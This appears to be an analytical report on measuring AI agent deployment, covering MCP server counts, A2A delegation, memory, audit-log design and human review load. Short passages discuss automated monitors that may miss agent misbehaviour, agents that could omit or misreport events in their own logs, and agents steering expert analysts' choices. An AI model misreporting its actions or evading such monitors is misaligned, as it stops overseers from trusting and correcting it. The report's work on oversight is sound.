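The formula doesn't include the number of calls or the approval setting. It also gives more weight to servers with more tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found a median of eight tools per server among 195 working servers from a random sample, but one server had 300. Installing that server once would count as much as installing the payment company's server 30 times.

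A few popular packages could account for most of the trend. The 13 most downloaded npm servers in Stein's data received 79% of all npm downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI received 43%. Stein attributes much of the shift to tools that control browsers and computers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. If 90% of the tools in browser-control packages were action tools, and the share in all other packages stayed at 27%, the overall share would still reach 65% once browser-control packages made up 60% of tool downloads. Playwright is widely used for testing websites, so many of these agents may just be clicking through a page that a programmer has recently built. Anyone repeating the study should publish the action share with and without the largest packages, because mislabeling one of them could shift the result by several points.

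Installations are also a poor guide to how much people use a tool. Coding agents often run on temporary virtual machines, and each new machine may download the server again. A company that starts 100 such machines a day can add 100 downloads a day, while a person who uses one server on one laptop for a year may add only one. Ready-made chatbot connectors, remote servers and companies' private tools add none. Stein concludes that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. In a partial check that supports this, IT tools made up about 80% of recorded use on Smithery, which includes some remote servers, compared with 90% of downloads.

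A move to general-purpose tools could even increase the number of approvals if people kept their permission settings. Stein notes that users of Claude Code can permit or block a narrow tool in advance, while potentially risky general-purpose tools, such as those that fetch data from websites, require the user's review.

The action share is more useful for estimating the size of the population, which includes only agents with action tools. Suppose 1,000 deployments have action tools and the joint share is 10%. If that number grows to 5,000 and the joint share stays the same, autonomous deployments rise from 100 to 500. Tool counts could give early warning of such growth if another source supplies the joint share.

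### Published, downloaded and live servers

Counts of MCP servers from 2026 range from 640 to more than 78,000, mainly because researchers counted different things. If a developer puts a payment server on GitHub and nobody installs it, it counts as one published server with no downloads. If 200 shops install it on their own computers, npm may record 200 downloads, but an internet scan finds nothing because local servers have no public address. If the developer instead hosts one copy for all 200 shops, a scan finds one live server and npm records no downloads.

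Counts of published servers are the highest. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found 78,302 candidate server projects in June 2026 by searching registries, package libraries and public code, but has not yet measured how many are false positives. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 MCP-related GitHub repositories in the same month, including many that use the standard without being servers. It kept 33,319 after removing empty, inactive and apparently experimental projects.

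New repositories in that filtered set peaked at 4,026 in March 2026 and then declined. The researchers think the decline is probably an artefact, because a project needed at least three stars, three contributors or 50 code updates to qualify, and the newest projects had had little time to reach any of these thresholds. Stein's one-star requirement probably makes the counts for the latest months too low for the same reason.

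Many published servers don't work as published. Afsar drew 400 npm servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. 49% started, 13% needed credentials, and 38% failed to start. Some of the failed servers might have worked on a second attempt, but a count of published servers still includes many that few people could be using.

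Configuration files are better evidence of deployment, because a project has to name an MCP server in them before its agent can connect to it. Tounoussi and colleagues found only 9,200 such entries in public projects. They caution that a configured server may never run, and the count excludes private projects, where most companies keep their work.

To find live servers, researchers contact addresses on the internet and count those that respond as MCP servers. The total depends heavily on where they look. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that the company had found 12,520 live services by 28 April 2026, four days after it began scanning for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The number of servers is very unlikely to have grown by two-thirds in eight days, so most of the increase must come from wider scanning. There are also fewer separate projects than services, since one internet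 address hosted 177 services and 43% of services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other.

Other scans gave lower totals. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems and confirmed 7,973 live servers among 28,715 candidates. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that a scan by the security company Bitsight, which counted only servers without access controls, found about 1,000. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 such servers. The difference between about 1,000 and 3,233 doesn't establish growth, because the researchers may have searched in different ways.

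*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports the lowest total, with 640 live servers confirmed in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. The scans found 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. The first was a trial with fewer sources, so the early rise does not show growth. Three days after the third scan, 193 of its 464 servers (42%) no longer responded, which Padilla takes as a sign that many deployments are short-lived.

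A random sample suggests that MCP servers are usually more stable than Padilla's scans imply. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted the same 1,000 remote addresses from the official registry on 24 October and 24 November. In October, 626 responded as MCP servers without a login and another 292 required one. A month later, 86 of the 626 no longer responded in the same way, 46 of them on a single host with connection problems. A loss of 14% in a month is hard to reconcile with 42% in three days, unless Padilla's scans were unstable or found unusually short-lived projects.

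The sample also gives a better estimate of how many servers are running. The registry listed 31,326 servers with a suitable remote address in October. If the sample is representative, about 19,600 of them responded without a login and 9,100 required one. Padilla's total was much smaller partly because the eleven sources searched did not include the official registry, and because servers that required a login before responding did not count as confirmed.

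| Source | Date | Unit counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Candidate server projects | 78,302 |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2026 | Records in the official registry | 49,562 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | GitHub repositories related to MCP, after filtering | 33,319 |
| Stein | February 2026 | Published servers with documented tools | 19,388 |
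| Stein | February 2026 | Monthly downloads | 14 million |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Entries in public configuration files | 9,200 |
| Censys | April 2026 | Live services | 12,520 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Live remote servers | 7,973 |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Live remote servers, over four scans | 640 |

The gap is widest for payments. Stein counted 1,578 published servers with payment tools, but Censys found nine live services that process payments. Their definitions differ, because Censys sorted services by searching for words in tool names, while Stein used a model to classify servers from their documentation. A scan also can't detect payment servers that shops install locally, and a careful company would put a remote one behind a login. Neither count is therefore evidence of how often agents make payments.

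### What the newest counts add

The official registry has grown quickly since Stein's data ended. Afsar counted 16,548 servers there on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. By 24 October, Wang and colleagues had found 49,562 records. In February the registry was only about a tenth the size of Smithery, so some of this growth may come from developers listing servers that already existed.

The shift toward remote servers matters more for measurement. Servers with a remote address made up 48% of the registry in July, 55% in August and 63% in October, even though Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition for the last figure. A remote server needs no download, so npm and PyPI cover a shrinking part of what agents use. If remote servers offer a different mix of tools from local ones, the action share in a new download count could change just because users had moved from one kind to the other.

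A revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 removed the opening exchange that earlier scans used to recognise servers. In November, 26 of the 549 servers that responded to Wang and colleagues without requiring a login used only the revised protocol, so a scanner that relied on the old exchange would have missed them.

None of these newer studies sorts tools by whether they take actions, so they can't be used to update Stein's 65%. Sorting them could in principle take little work, because MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or as capable of destroying data. But Afsar found that 59% of the tools in the random sample had no such markings.

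### If agents write their own tools

Stein warns that this method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. AI assistance could raise or lower the number of public tools. Developers may publish more because AI makes tools easier to create, but an agent that can write a reliable tool for one task has no reason to publish it or to download someone else's.

Suppose the refund assistant has a general tool for running code. It can write a script that contacts the payment company and pays the customer without using a payment server. Download records would show one installation of a code tool, the same as for an assistant that only adds up columns of figures. The number of payment servers could therefore fall while agents make more payments.

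Agents may also rely less on MCP for work on the user's own computer. Zhou and colleagues describe Anthropic guidance that skills and command-line programs can often do this work, which leaves MCP mainly for reaching remote services. A skill is a set of instructions for a particular workflow, which may use several tools. Stein suggests tracking published skills as well, because they can show what people want a general-purpose tool to do. That would help measure workflows that people share, but not scripts that an agent writes and discards.

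Stein also proposes measuring agents' actions in the systems they affect. The payment company could count every refund an agent requests, whichever tool or script the agent uses, as long as agents identify themselves. To tell whether a clerk had agreed to a refund, the company would also need the shop's software to send a record of any approval with the request.

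## Finding evidence of memory and delegation between agents

Approval can be inspected because a coding agent has a permission setting, and the software can read its value in every session. Memory and delegation have no equivalent setting in a standard place.

The refund assistant's faulty note about broken lamps could be a text file on the shop's server, a row in its database or a line the assistant added to its own instructions. Claude Code, for example, keeps its memory in a hierarchy of text files. When the shop's software next calls the model, it includes the note in the request with the rest of the text. The model's provider receives the note but can't tell whether the assistant wrote it last week or the clerk typed it this morning, and outsiders can't see any of this.

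Delegation inside one system is just as hard to see. If the assistant starts a subagent to examine a photograph, the shop's software runs more of its own code, and the provider receives more requests from the same account. Those requests may not show that one agent started the other. Outsiders might see delegation only when one system delegates to another in a standard format, so the A2A protocol is the obvious place to start counting.

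### How a task travels through A2A

Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how agents use it. If the shop's assistant wants to know whether a parcel was damaged on the way, the exchange with the courier runs as follows:

1. The courier publishes an agent card at a fixed path on its web domain. The card gives the agent's name, its skills with example requests, the addresses where it accepts work and the login it requires.
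2. The assistant's software fetches the card and passes the descriptions to the model, which decides whether this agent suits the job.
3. The assistant sends a message with the parcel number. The courier's agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own ID.
4. The task moves through a fixed set of states. It can pause for more information or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The assistant can check on it at intervals, keep a connection open or ask for a notification.
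5. The courier's agent returns the result, such as a damage report, and the assistant carries on with the refund.

Even a complete record of this traffic would leave gaps. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the shop's assistant doesn't learn its tools, memory, model or plan. The courier's agent might remember every parcel the shop has asked about, or pass the question to a third company, and the shop's record would look the same. A count of tasks would also miss some requests, because an agent may answer a simple request without opening a task.

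### 150 organisations and 310 agent cards

The usual evidence that A2A has spread is the number of organisations that support it. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), that number grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in the year to April 2026. The announcement also reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but gives no number of deployments or delegated tasks. The number of supporters does not measure use, because a supporting organisation may run thousands of connected agents or none.

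The count of A2A supporters is also too coarse to show recent change. In August, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) still put it at over 150.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for the agents themselves. They requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains from the March 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 unique valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

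Such a scan would miss many working agents. A company can keep its agents on a private network, or share their cards with other agents through a registry or a configuration file. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) describes one such registry, which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers its customers. Some public cards are not at the standard path. The software company Vectara serves its version 1.0 card from a longer path, according to its *A2A Protocol*. Because the scan covered registered domains, it would probably also have missed agents on their own subdomains.

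A search of web domains would probably also miss delegation on phones. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps. A phone assistant could easily account for more delegation than all 310 cards.

The test for a valid card may have excluded cards in an older format. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues accepted a card only if it had all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires. One field lists the addresses and connection types that the agent supports. Cards in the previous version, 0.3, had a single address instead, and Quarkus, a Java software project, tells developers who upgrade to replace the old fields with the new list. If the validator worked as described, it rejected every card that was only in the old format. A card that served both versions could still pass, because the new list can include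 addresses for version 0.3.

Cards in the old format were probably common, because the developers of A2A finalised version 1.0 only on 12 March 2026 and its JavaScript toolkit wasn't generally available until 22 July. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many cards they discarded. If a share *q* of otherwise valid public cards used only the old format, the full count would be 310 / (1 − *q*), or 620 if half were old and 3,100 if nine in ten were. Even 3,100 would be only one card for every 11,600 domains, so excluding old cards is unlikely, on its own, to have concealed a large public network of agents. Far more agents could be missing because they are private or their cards are at unusual addresses.

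Cards are also hard to use as a measure of delegation because they advertise agents that accept tasks, while the joint share depends on agents that hand tasks out, which need no card. The courier's one card could serve 10,000 shops or none. A published card therefore passes neither the strict nor the loose test for peer delegation.

A repeated scan could still be a useful leading indicator, since companies have to make an agent reachable before others can delegate to it. The scan should accept both card formats, try the file name that A2A used until July 2025, and report how many responses it rejected and why. It would still cover only one standard, while *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent communication protocols, including MCP.

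### What Eon found when it used A2A

An outside count can miss much of the delegation between agents, as one company's account shows. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz, an assistant built by the cloud data company Eon. Buzz answers questions using a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. A root agent chooses a specialist agent, passes it the question and assembles the reply.

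About twenty specialists run in the same service as the root agent, which calls them as ordinary functions. Three cases needed A2A: an agent with credentials for live systems, an agent that manages the definitions behind the company's data, and agents that customers build themselves. If each case is one agent, someone counting A2A connections would find three of about 23 specialists.

Any specialist with its own tools passes the loose test for delegation once it receives a task. A customer's agent also passes the strict test, because Buzz doesn't direct how it works. The other two agents that use A2A probably pass the strict test too, since they run separately and choose their own methods.

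Eon's engineers had to add a way to trace who had asked each question. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" can differ by team and region, so the right answer depends on who is asking. A2A has no dedicated field for that person, so the receiving agent would otherwise see only that Buzz's service account sent the question. The engineers put the user's identity into the ID that groups the messages in a conversation, and the receiving agent reads data with that user's permissions. This works because Eon controls both ends of the conversation. The shop couldn't count on the courier's agent to interpret such an ID the same way.

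The answers also arrived without their sources. An agent could report that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times in a week, but not which tables it had used, how recent they were or what counted as success. Eon wrote an extension to A2A that sends the database query, the sources and any caveats along with the answer. If this attachment is malformed, the software silently drops it and shows the answer anyway. An auditor who finds no sources therefore can't tell whether the agent sent none or the software dropped them.

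Other faults could distort a count of delegations. Long requests to one agent failed after exactly sixty seconds, as did every retry, so a simple log of requests would show several delegations for one job that never finished. Some errors came back without text, and the root agent then answered from the information it already had. Someone reading a log of outgoing requests would think the specialist had helped.

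Schifter is frank about these problems, but the article does not report how much work is delegated. It is also unclear whether Buzz belongs in the joint share, because Buzz mainly answers questions and may have no action tools.

### Indirect signs

Few companies publish an account as detailed as Eon's, so an analyst also has to consider weaker signs. Most of these signs fail both the strict and the loose test because they show what an agent could do rather than what it did.

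| Sign | Test passed for memory | Test passed for delegation | Published figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product documentation | Neither | Neither | None; the latest index describes 2025 |
| Memory on by default | Neither | Neither | None found |
| Saved skills in use | Loose at most, unless the agent wrote the skill | Neither | 26.6% of Codex users |
| Subagents in use | Neither | Loose | 81% of power users and 15% of median users of Cursor |
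| Scheduled or always-on agents | Neither | Neither | None found |
| Agent frameworks in use | Neither | Neither | Nearly 18% of organisations |
| Records linking parent and child agents | Neither | Loose, or strict if they show who directs the child | None found |

The broadest review of product documentation is the AI Agent Index. According to its *Further Details*, the index is based on public information as of 31 December 2025 and involved no experimental testing. Of its 30 products, 20 supported MCP and six supported A2A. All six were among the index's 13 business platforms, so nearly half of those platforms offered a standard way to delegate to outside agents. However, a customer may never connect a second agent. More than six products could support A2A, because missing information was especially common in the part of the index that covers connections to other systems.

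The index also describes each product's memory, but its main findings don't report how many products have long-term memory. Anyone could count them from the published data. The count would give the share of prominent products that offer long-term memory, which may be very different from the share of deployments that use it.

The same problem affects memory that a provider switches on by default. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deployments leave memory on. In 600 of them the agent has saved something, and in 250 it has used saved information in a new task. Counting the deployments with memory on would give a share of 90%, but only 25% pass the strict test. No provider appears to have published the figures needed for this calculation.

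A tester can check a single agent for memory directly by mentioning a harmless invented fact in one session, such as new opening hours for a parcel depot, and setting a different task that depends on it in a later session. If the agent uses the fact, the tester should look at how it was stored. The agent passes the strict test if it saved a note itself, but only the loose one if the software automatically reloaded the old conversation.

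The closest published figure for memory is the share of Codex users who used skills, or saved instructions, which was 26.6% in OpenAI's usage data for the first half of 2026. This is mostly evidence that people reuse instructions. A skill that a person wrote passes only the loose test, like the clerk's preferences file.

There is better evidence on subagents, which pass the loose test for delegation. Cursor reports that 81% of its power users used them on 29 June 2026, compared with 15% of users in the median band. But Cursor groups users by how many tokens they consume, and subagents consume tokens, so some people may be power users because they run subagents, which would widen the gap. Neither percentage is a share of all users, and both describe a single day.

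The gap still matters for the joint share. Experienced Claude Code users also turn on full auto-approve more often than new users, so delegation and running without approval may tend to occur together. The data come from different products, so they only suggest an overlap.

Agents that run on a schedule or wait continuously for a trigger are better evidence about approval than about memory or delegation. On six of the business platforms in the index, an event such as a new email can start an agent that finishes its work without human involvement. A nightly agent may well keep a record of where it stopped, which would pass the loose test for memory, but running on a schedule doesn't prove that it does. There appears to be no published count of always-on agents for 2026.

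Developers often build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code for connecting models, tools and other agents. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses monitoring data from more than a thousand customers, found that the share of organisations using agent frameworks rose from 9% in early 2025 to nearly 18% by 2026, according to DZone. Monitoring data is better evidence of real use than a download count. But a developer can use a framework such as LangChain to build a single agent that never delegates. No 2026 download figure for specifically multi-agent frameworks seems to be available.

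Tracing data could provide much stronger evidence. A trace records the steps that follow from a request and links each step to the one that caused it. If one agent starts another, the trace shows them as parent and child. The A2A toolkit can produce traces in OpenTelemetry, an open format that many monitoring products can read. Ghumare advises developers to label the traces with A2A's task and conversation IDs. At present, each layer keeps separate records, so an investigator may have to match the shop's request, the courier's task and the courier's tool calls by hand. A monitoring company could count parent-child links across its customers without reading any messages, but none appears to have published such a count.

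### The log fields that would settle the matter

Recording five fields for every tool call and every task passed between agents would provide the evidence for all three tests. Each entry also needs a time, a session ID and a description of the event.

| Field | What to record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A lasting ID for the agent set-up | Which deployment acted |
| Parent agent | The agent that assigned the task, the task ID, and whether the parent directs the child | Whether delegation passes the loose or the strict test |
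| Responsible person | The person or team that controls the settings, and the person who made the request | Who is answerable, and who asked |
| Memory read or written | An ID for each stored item, who wrote it and in which session | Whether memory passes the loose or the strict test |
| Approval event | The exact action, who agreed to it and when, or "none" | Whether a person approved the action before it happened |

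For a refund on a broken lamp, the main entries might be:

| Time | Event | Agent | Parent | Responsible person | Memory | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Looks up refund rule | Refund assistant | None | Refunds manager | Reads note 17, which it wrote on 3 March | Not needed |
| 09:14:05 | Checks parcel | Courier's agent | Refund assistant, which doesn't direct it | Courier's service manager | Unknown | Not needed |
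| 09:14:31 | Pays €40 | Refund assistant | None | Refunds manager | None | None |

The session in these three entries passes all the strict tests, provided the assistant used no other action tools that waited for approval. The assistant used its own earlier note for a new refund, delegated a check to an agent it doesn't direct, and paid without a person's approval. If the clerk had clicked "approve" at 09:15, the timestamps would show that the approval came too late.

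A2A supplies only some of this information. Its cards identify agents, and its task IDs link a request to the work that follows. A digital signature can show who published a card, but not who made the request. An official extension adds IDs for tracing, but Kang and Diponegoro point out that it doesn't create a tamper-evident log, in which later changes would be detectable.

Approval also needs a separate record. A2A lets an agent pause a task until it receives authorisation, and a chain of agents can pass that request back to a person. But as Ghumare explains, the pause itself doesn't authorise anything. It also doesn't show whether a person or another agent eventually gave permission, so the log should record who did and the exact action they approved.

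Each organisation has to log its own agents' memory, because A2A by design doesn't expose it to the other side. The shop can record that it sent a task to the courier, and the courier can record what its agent remembered while doing the task. An investigator can then match the two records using a shared task ID.

The software around the agent should write these entries, because an agent that keeps its own log could omit or misreport an event. The log should also distinguish "none" from "unknown". Recording the ID of a memory instead of its contents keeps most customer information out of the log.

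Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At 500 bytes per entry, the shop's 9,500 daily tool calls would take up less than 5 megabytes. For a survey or inspection, the shop could report how many sessions used an action tool and how many of those had all three properties, without handing over the log.

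## Checking whether people can keep up with the agents they oversee

An approval entry in such a log can show that a clerk clicked "approve" before a refund went out, but not that the clerk looked at the photograph of the lamp. Because a person who clicks without reading still counts as approving, the joint share could be zero in a company where nobody checks anything. To find out whether oversight works, an analyst has to compare how much review the agents require with how much time people have for it, then test whether the review catches errors.

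### Review load

Review load is the number of hours a person would need to review one hour of agents' work. If one person oversees *n* agents, each agent makes *d* decisions an hour that call for review, and a proper review takes *s* seconds, the load is:

*L* = *n* × *d* × *s* / 3,600

If 20 agents each make 30 decisions an hour and a person takes 15 seconds to review each decision, every hour of operation requires 2.5 hours of review. One person reviewing full time can therefore check at most 40% of the decisions, and someone who can spare only half of each hour can check at most 20%.

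| Agents per person | Review load | Most that one full-time reviewer can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 50 | 6.25 | 16% |

Even eight agents would be too many in practice, because the reviewer could never take a break and requests don't arrive at even intervals.

When the load exceeds 1, the approval setting determines whether agents wait for review or proceed without it. With per-action approval, each of the 20 agents works for two minutes before it needs a decision, but the reviewer takes five minutes to get through all 20 requests. Each agent is therefore idle for three minutes out of every five. A person approves every action, but the agents do only 40% of the work they could. With auto-approve, the agents do all the work, and at least 60% of their decisions go ahead without review.

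The reviewer can also speed up. At six seconds per decision, the load falls to exactly 1, the queue disappears, and the log looks its best, with a person's approval for all 600 decisions in the hour. An analyst can detect this haste from the timestamps, since someone who approves 600 decisions in an hour spends at most six seconds on each, on average. But timestamps can't confirm that a review was careful, because a long gap between two approvals may mean either careful reading or a break.

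For the same reason, *s* should be measured by timing careful reviewers on similar decisions. If it were based on the time people currently take, hurried reviewing would make the load look manageable. Six seconds may be plenty to review a request to open a file, but far too little to review a refund that involves a photograph and two reports from other companies' agents.

A company can reduce *d* by reviewing only some kinds of decision, as the online shop did when it stopped reviewing lookups. It should then publish the load alongside a list of what nobody reviews.

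### Anthropic's figures for its own agents

Two studies that Anthropic conducted on itself in autumn 2026 give a rough idea of the review load at a company that uses many agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that AI companies measure how much of their research and development AI performs, how well they oversee their agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents need this oversight partly because they pass dozens of separate tasks to subagents.

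In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the study. If each agent made 30 decisions an hour and each decision took 15 seconds to review, checking them all would take 3,750 people working around the clock, and Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees.

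The company relies on automatic monitoring instead. All of the agents' actions passed through the monitor, which blocked 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehaviour. Park notes that, to tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitor detects known faults, and independent testers would have to try to get past it.

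Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on over 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. An AI model made these ratings, so a third party or another company's model should check them. The 26% can't replace the joint share, because an agent can lead a project and still need a person's consent to act. For example, it might choose the next experiment but need approval to start it.

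*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), another Korean summary. Both ratios understate the total amount of agent work, because the six-to-one figure leaves out groups of agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

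If the interactive agents ran only during working hours, each employee would oversee an average of six at a time. If each agent made 30 decisions an hour and each decision took 15 seconds to review, the employee would spend 45 minutes of every hour reviewing them. If the agents also ran overnight, fewer would be active at any one time, but their overnight decisions would accumulate until morning.

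*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The meaning of the six-to-one ratio therefore depends on whether it includes waiting. If the 80% applies to the same sessions, a ratio that includes waiting means agents worked only 1.2 hours per employee hour, while one that excludes it means employees had 30 hours of sessions open for every hour they worked.

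Waiting for approval matters because it gives a company a reason to stop requiring approval. It isn't bad for oversight in itself, since an agent that is waiting for a person isn't acting without one. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. If it isn't, a queue does little harm and the case for removing approval is weaker.

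Wilmers and colleagues also used the average number of tokens agents produce per session to estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If output per person doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Reading time is only a rough guide to review load, because reviewers don't need to read every draft an agent discards, but checking one figure in a contract can take longer than reading the whole page.

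Employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing and by monitoring the agents' work, which the study calls "meta-work". Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on a Guardian article, instead gives 22% as the share of employees' time. These are different quantities, since employees also spend time outside interactive sessions.

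### Early case or exception

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be an early sign of how work will change elsewhere. This is plausible because the company sells much the same tools its staff use, and programmers at other companies already run several agents at once. If an insurance company needs only cheaper and better models to work the way Anthropic does, it may face the same queues in a year or two.

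But there are good reasons to treat Anthropic as an exception. Its employees know the models unusually well and start on harder problems as soon as a new one is available. One of them described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. The company also discourages work in unlogged meetings and private messages, so its agents can find information that most firms never write down. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), an earlier internal study, acknowledges that the company's engineers are in a privileged position.

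Anthropic also has an interest in how the results look. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the October study's motives and framing because it came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. The company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would help, but doesn't guarantee that the public can check the results. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material.

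Anthropic's figures are therefore better evidence of what can happen to review load than of its level at other companies. Those companies could test whether Anthropic is an early case by publishing agent-hours per employee hour, the share of session time spent waiting, and the auto-approve rate for the same months. If the share of time spent waiting rises first and the auto-approve rate rises later, they are following Anthropic's pattern.

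### The dispute over approval and monitoring

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much oversight remains when people stop approving each action. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often but also interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift to active monitoring. The company opposes rules that would require approval of every action. In February, it proposed instead new infrastructure for monitoring agents after deployment and new ways for people and AI to manage risk together.

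The amount of review required supports part of this. If one person had to approve every decision by 20 agents, the agents would sit idle or each review would last six seconds, and probably both.

There is also some evidence that code quality has held up. Anthropic compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters went on to add much more code. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that people deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code written by people. But the study acknowledges a limitation, which is that the engineers did not adopt agents at random. The reversal rate could also have stayed low because engineers became worse at noticing faults, since someone usually has to notice a fault before reverting the code.

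Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this is a real danger, because overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them. Some of this erosion happens quickly. People lose attention as they approve one request after another, which is known as approval fatigue. They also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view. For example, a clerk who sees a draft refund of €40 before looking at the lamp is more likely to agree with that amount than one who looks at the lamp first.

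Other damage builds up over months. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which an operator gets less practice as a machine takes over more of the job, and so is less able to step in when it fails. After a year of approving refunds, a clerk may have forgotten how to tell courier damage from a manufacturing fault, and a new clerk may never learn. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers who train models on human feedback may pass the effects of poor oversight on to later agents.

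This position paper collects other people's findings and doesn't report a new experiment. Many of those findings concern older kinds of automation, chatbots or essay writing. They make the erosion plausible for agents but don't show how large or how fast it is.

The closest evidence on agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. Both sides can draw on it. The developers described four forms of oversight, and two of them, control in advance and joint planning, take place before the agent acts, which helps Anthropic's case. But the developers also took shortcuts. They treated passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still not work, and they took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. Some felt distant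 from the code they had to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Seventeen interviews can establish that such habits exist, but not how common they are or how many errors get through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described their current practice, so the interviews also can't show that anyone's ability had declined. The study isn't independent confirmation of the position paper, since Samir Passi co-wrote both.

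Some evidence for the critics comes from Anthropic. In its August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, along with 53 interviews, staff worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude's code. These worries don't show that skills have declined, but they carry weight because they come from people with good reason to like the product.

A stronger result came in October 2026 from Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. At points that called for judgement, the option the agent favoured was chosen at random. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there were two options each time and the agent had no influence, they would have done so about half the time. Because the option was random, the agent can't have been guessing what the analysts already preferred.

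The trial weakens the assumption that people who stay involved still make the important decisions. The analysts followed the agent on choices that a log would mostly have recorded as their own. The trial doesn't settle the dispute, though. Questions of this kind often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, and a single piece of work can't show whether skills fade over months.

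The two sides disagree less about approval than they first appear to. Approval fatigue is a reason not to ask for consent at every step, and Mitchell and colleagues want agents to interrupt people at well-chosen points. They also want companies to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. The two sides disagree about whether people who have monitored agents for a long time can still catch serious errors.

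A randomised trial could test whether people can keep up with the agents they oversee, which interruption rates can't show. Researchers would assign similar people to approve every action, to approve only consequential ones, or to monitor and interrupt. They would plant the same errors in each group's work for at least six months and have everyone do a task without an agent once a month. If Anthropic's view is right, the monitors would catch at least as many serious errors as the people who approve every action, and would continue to do so. If the critics are right, catch rates and performance on the unaided task would fall over time, but less among people who rotate or practise.

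The researchers would need about 290 planted errors per group at the start and again at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. They would need more in practice because errors shown to the same person are not independent tests. A tired person, for example, may miss several.

### Measures of working oversight

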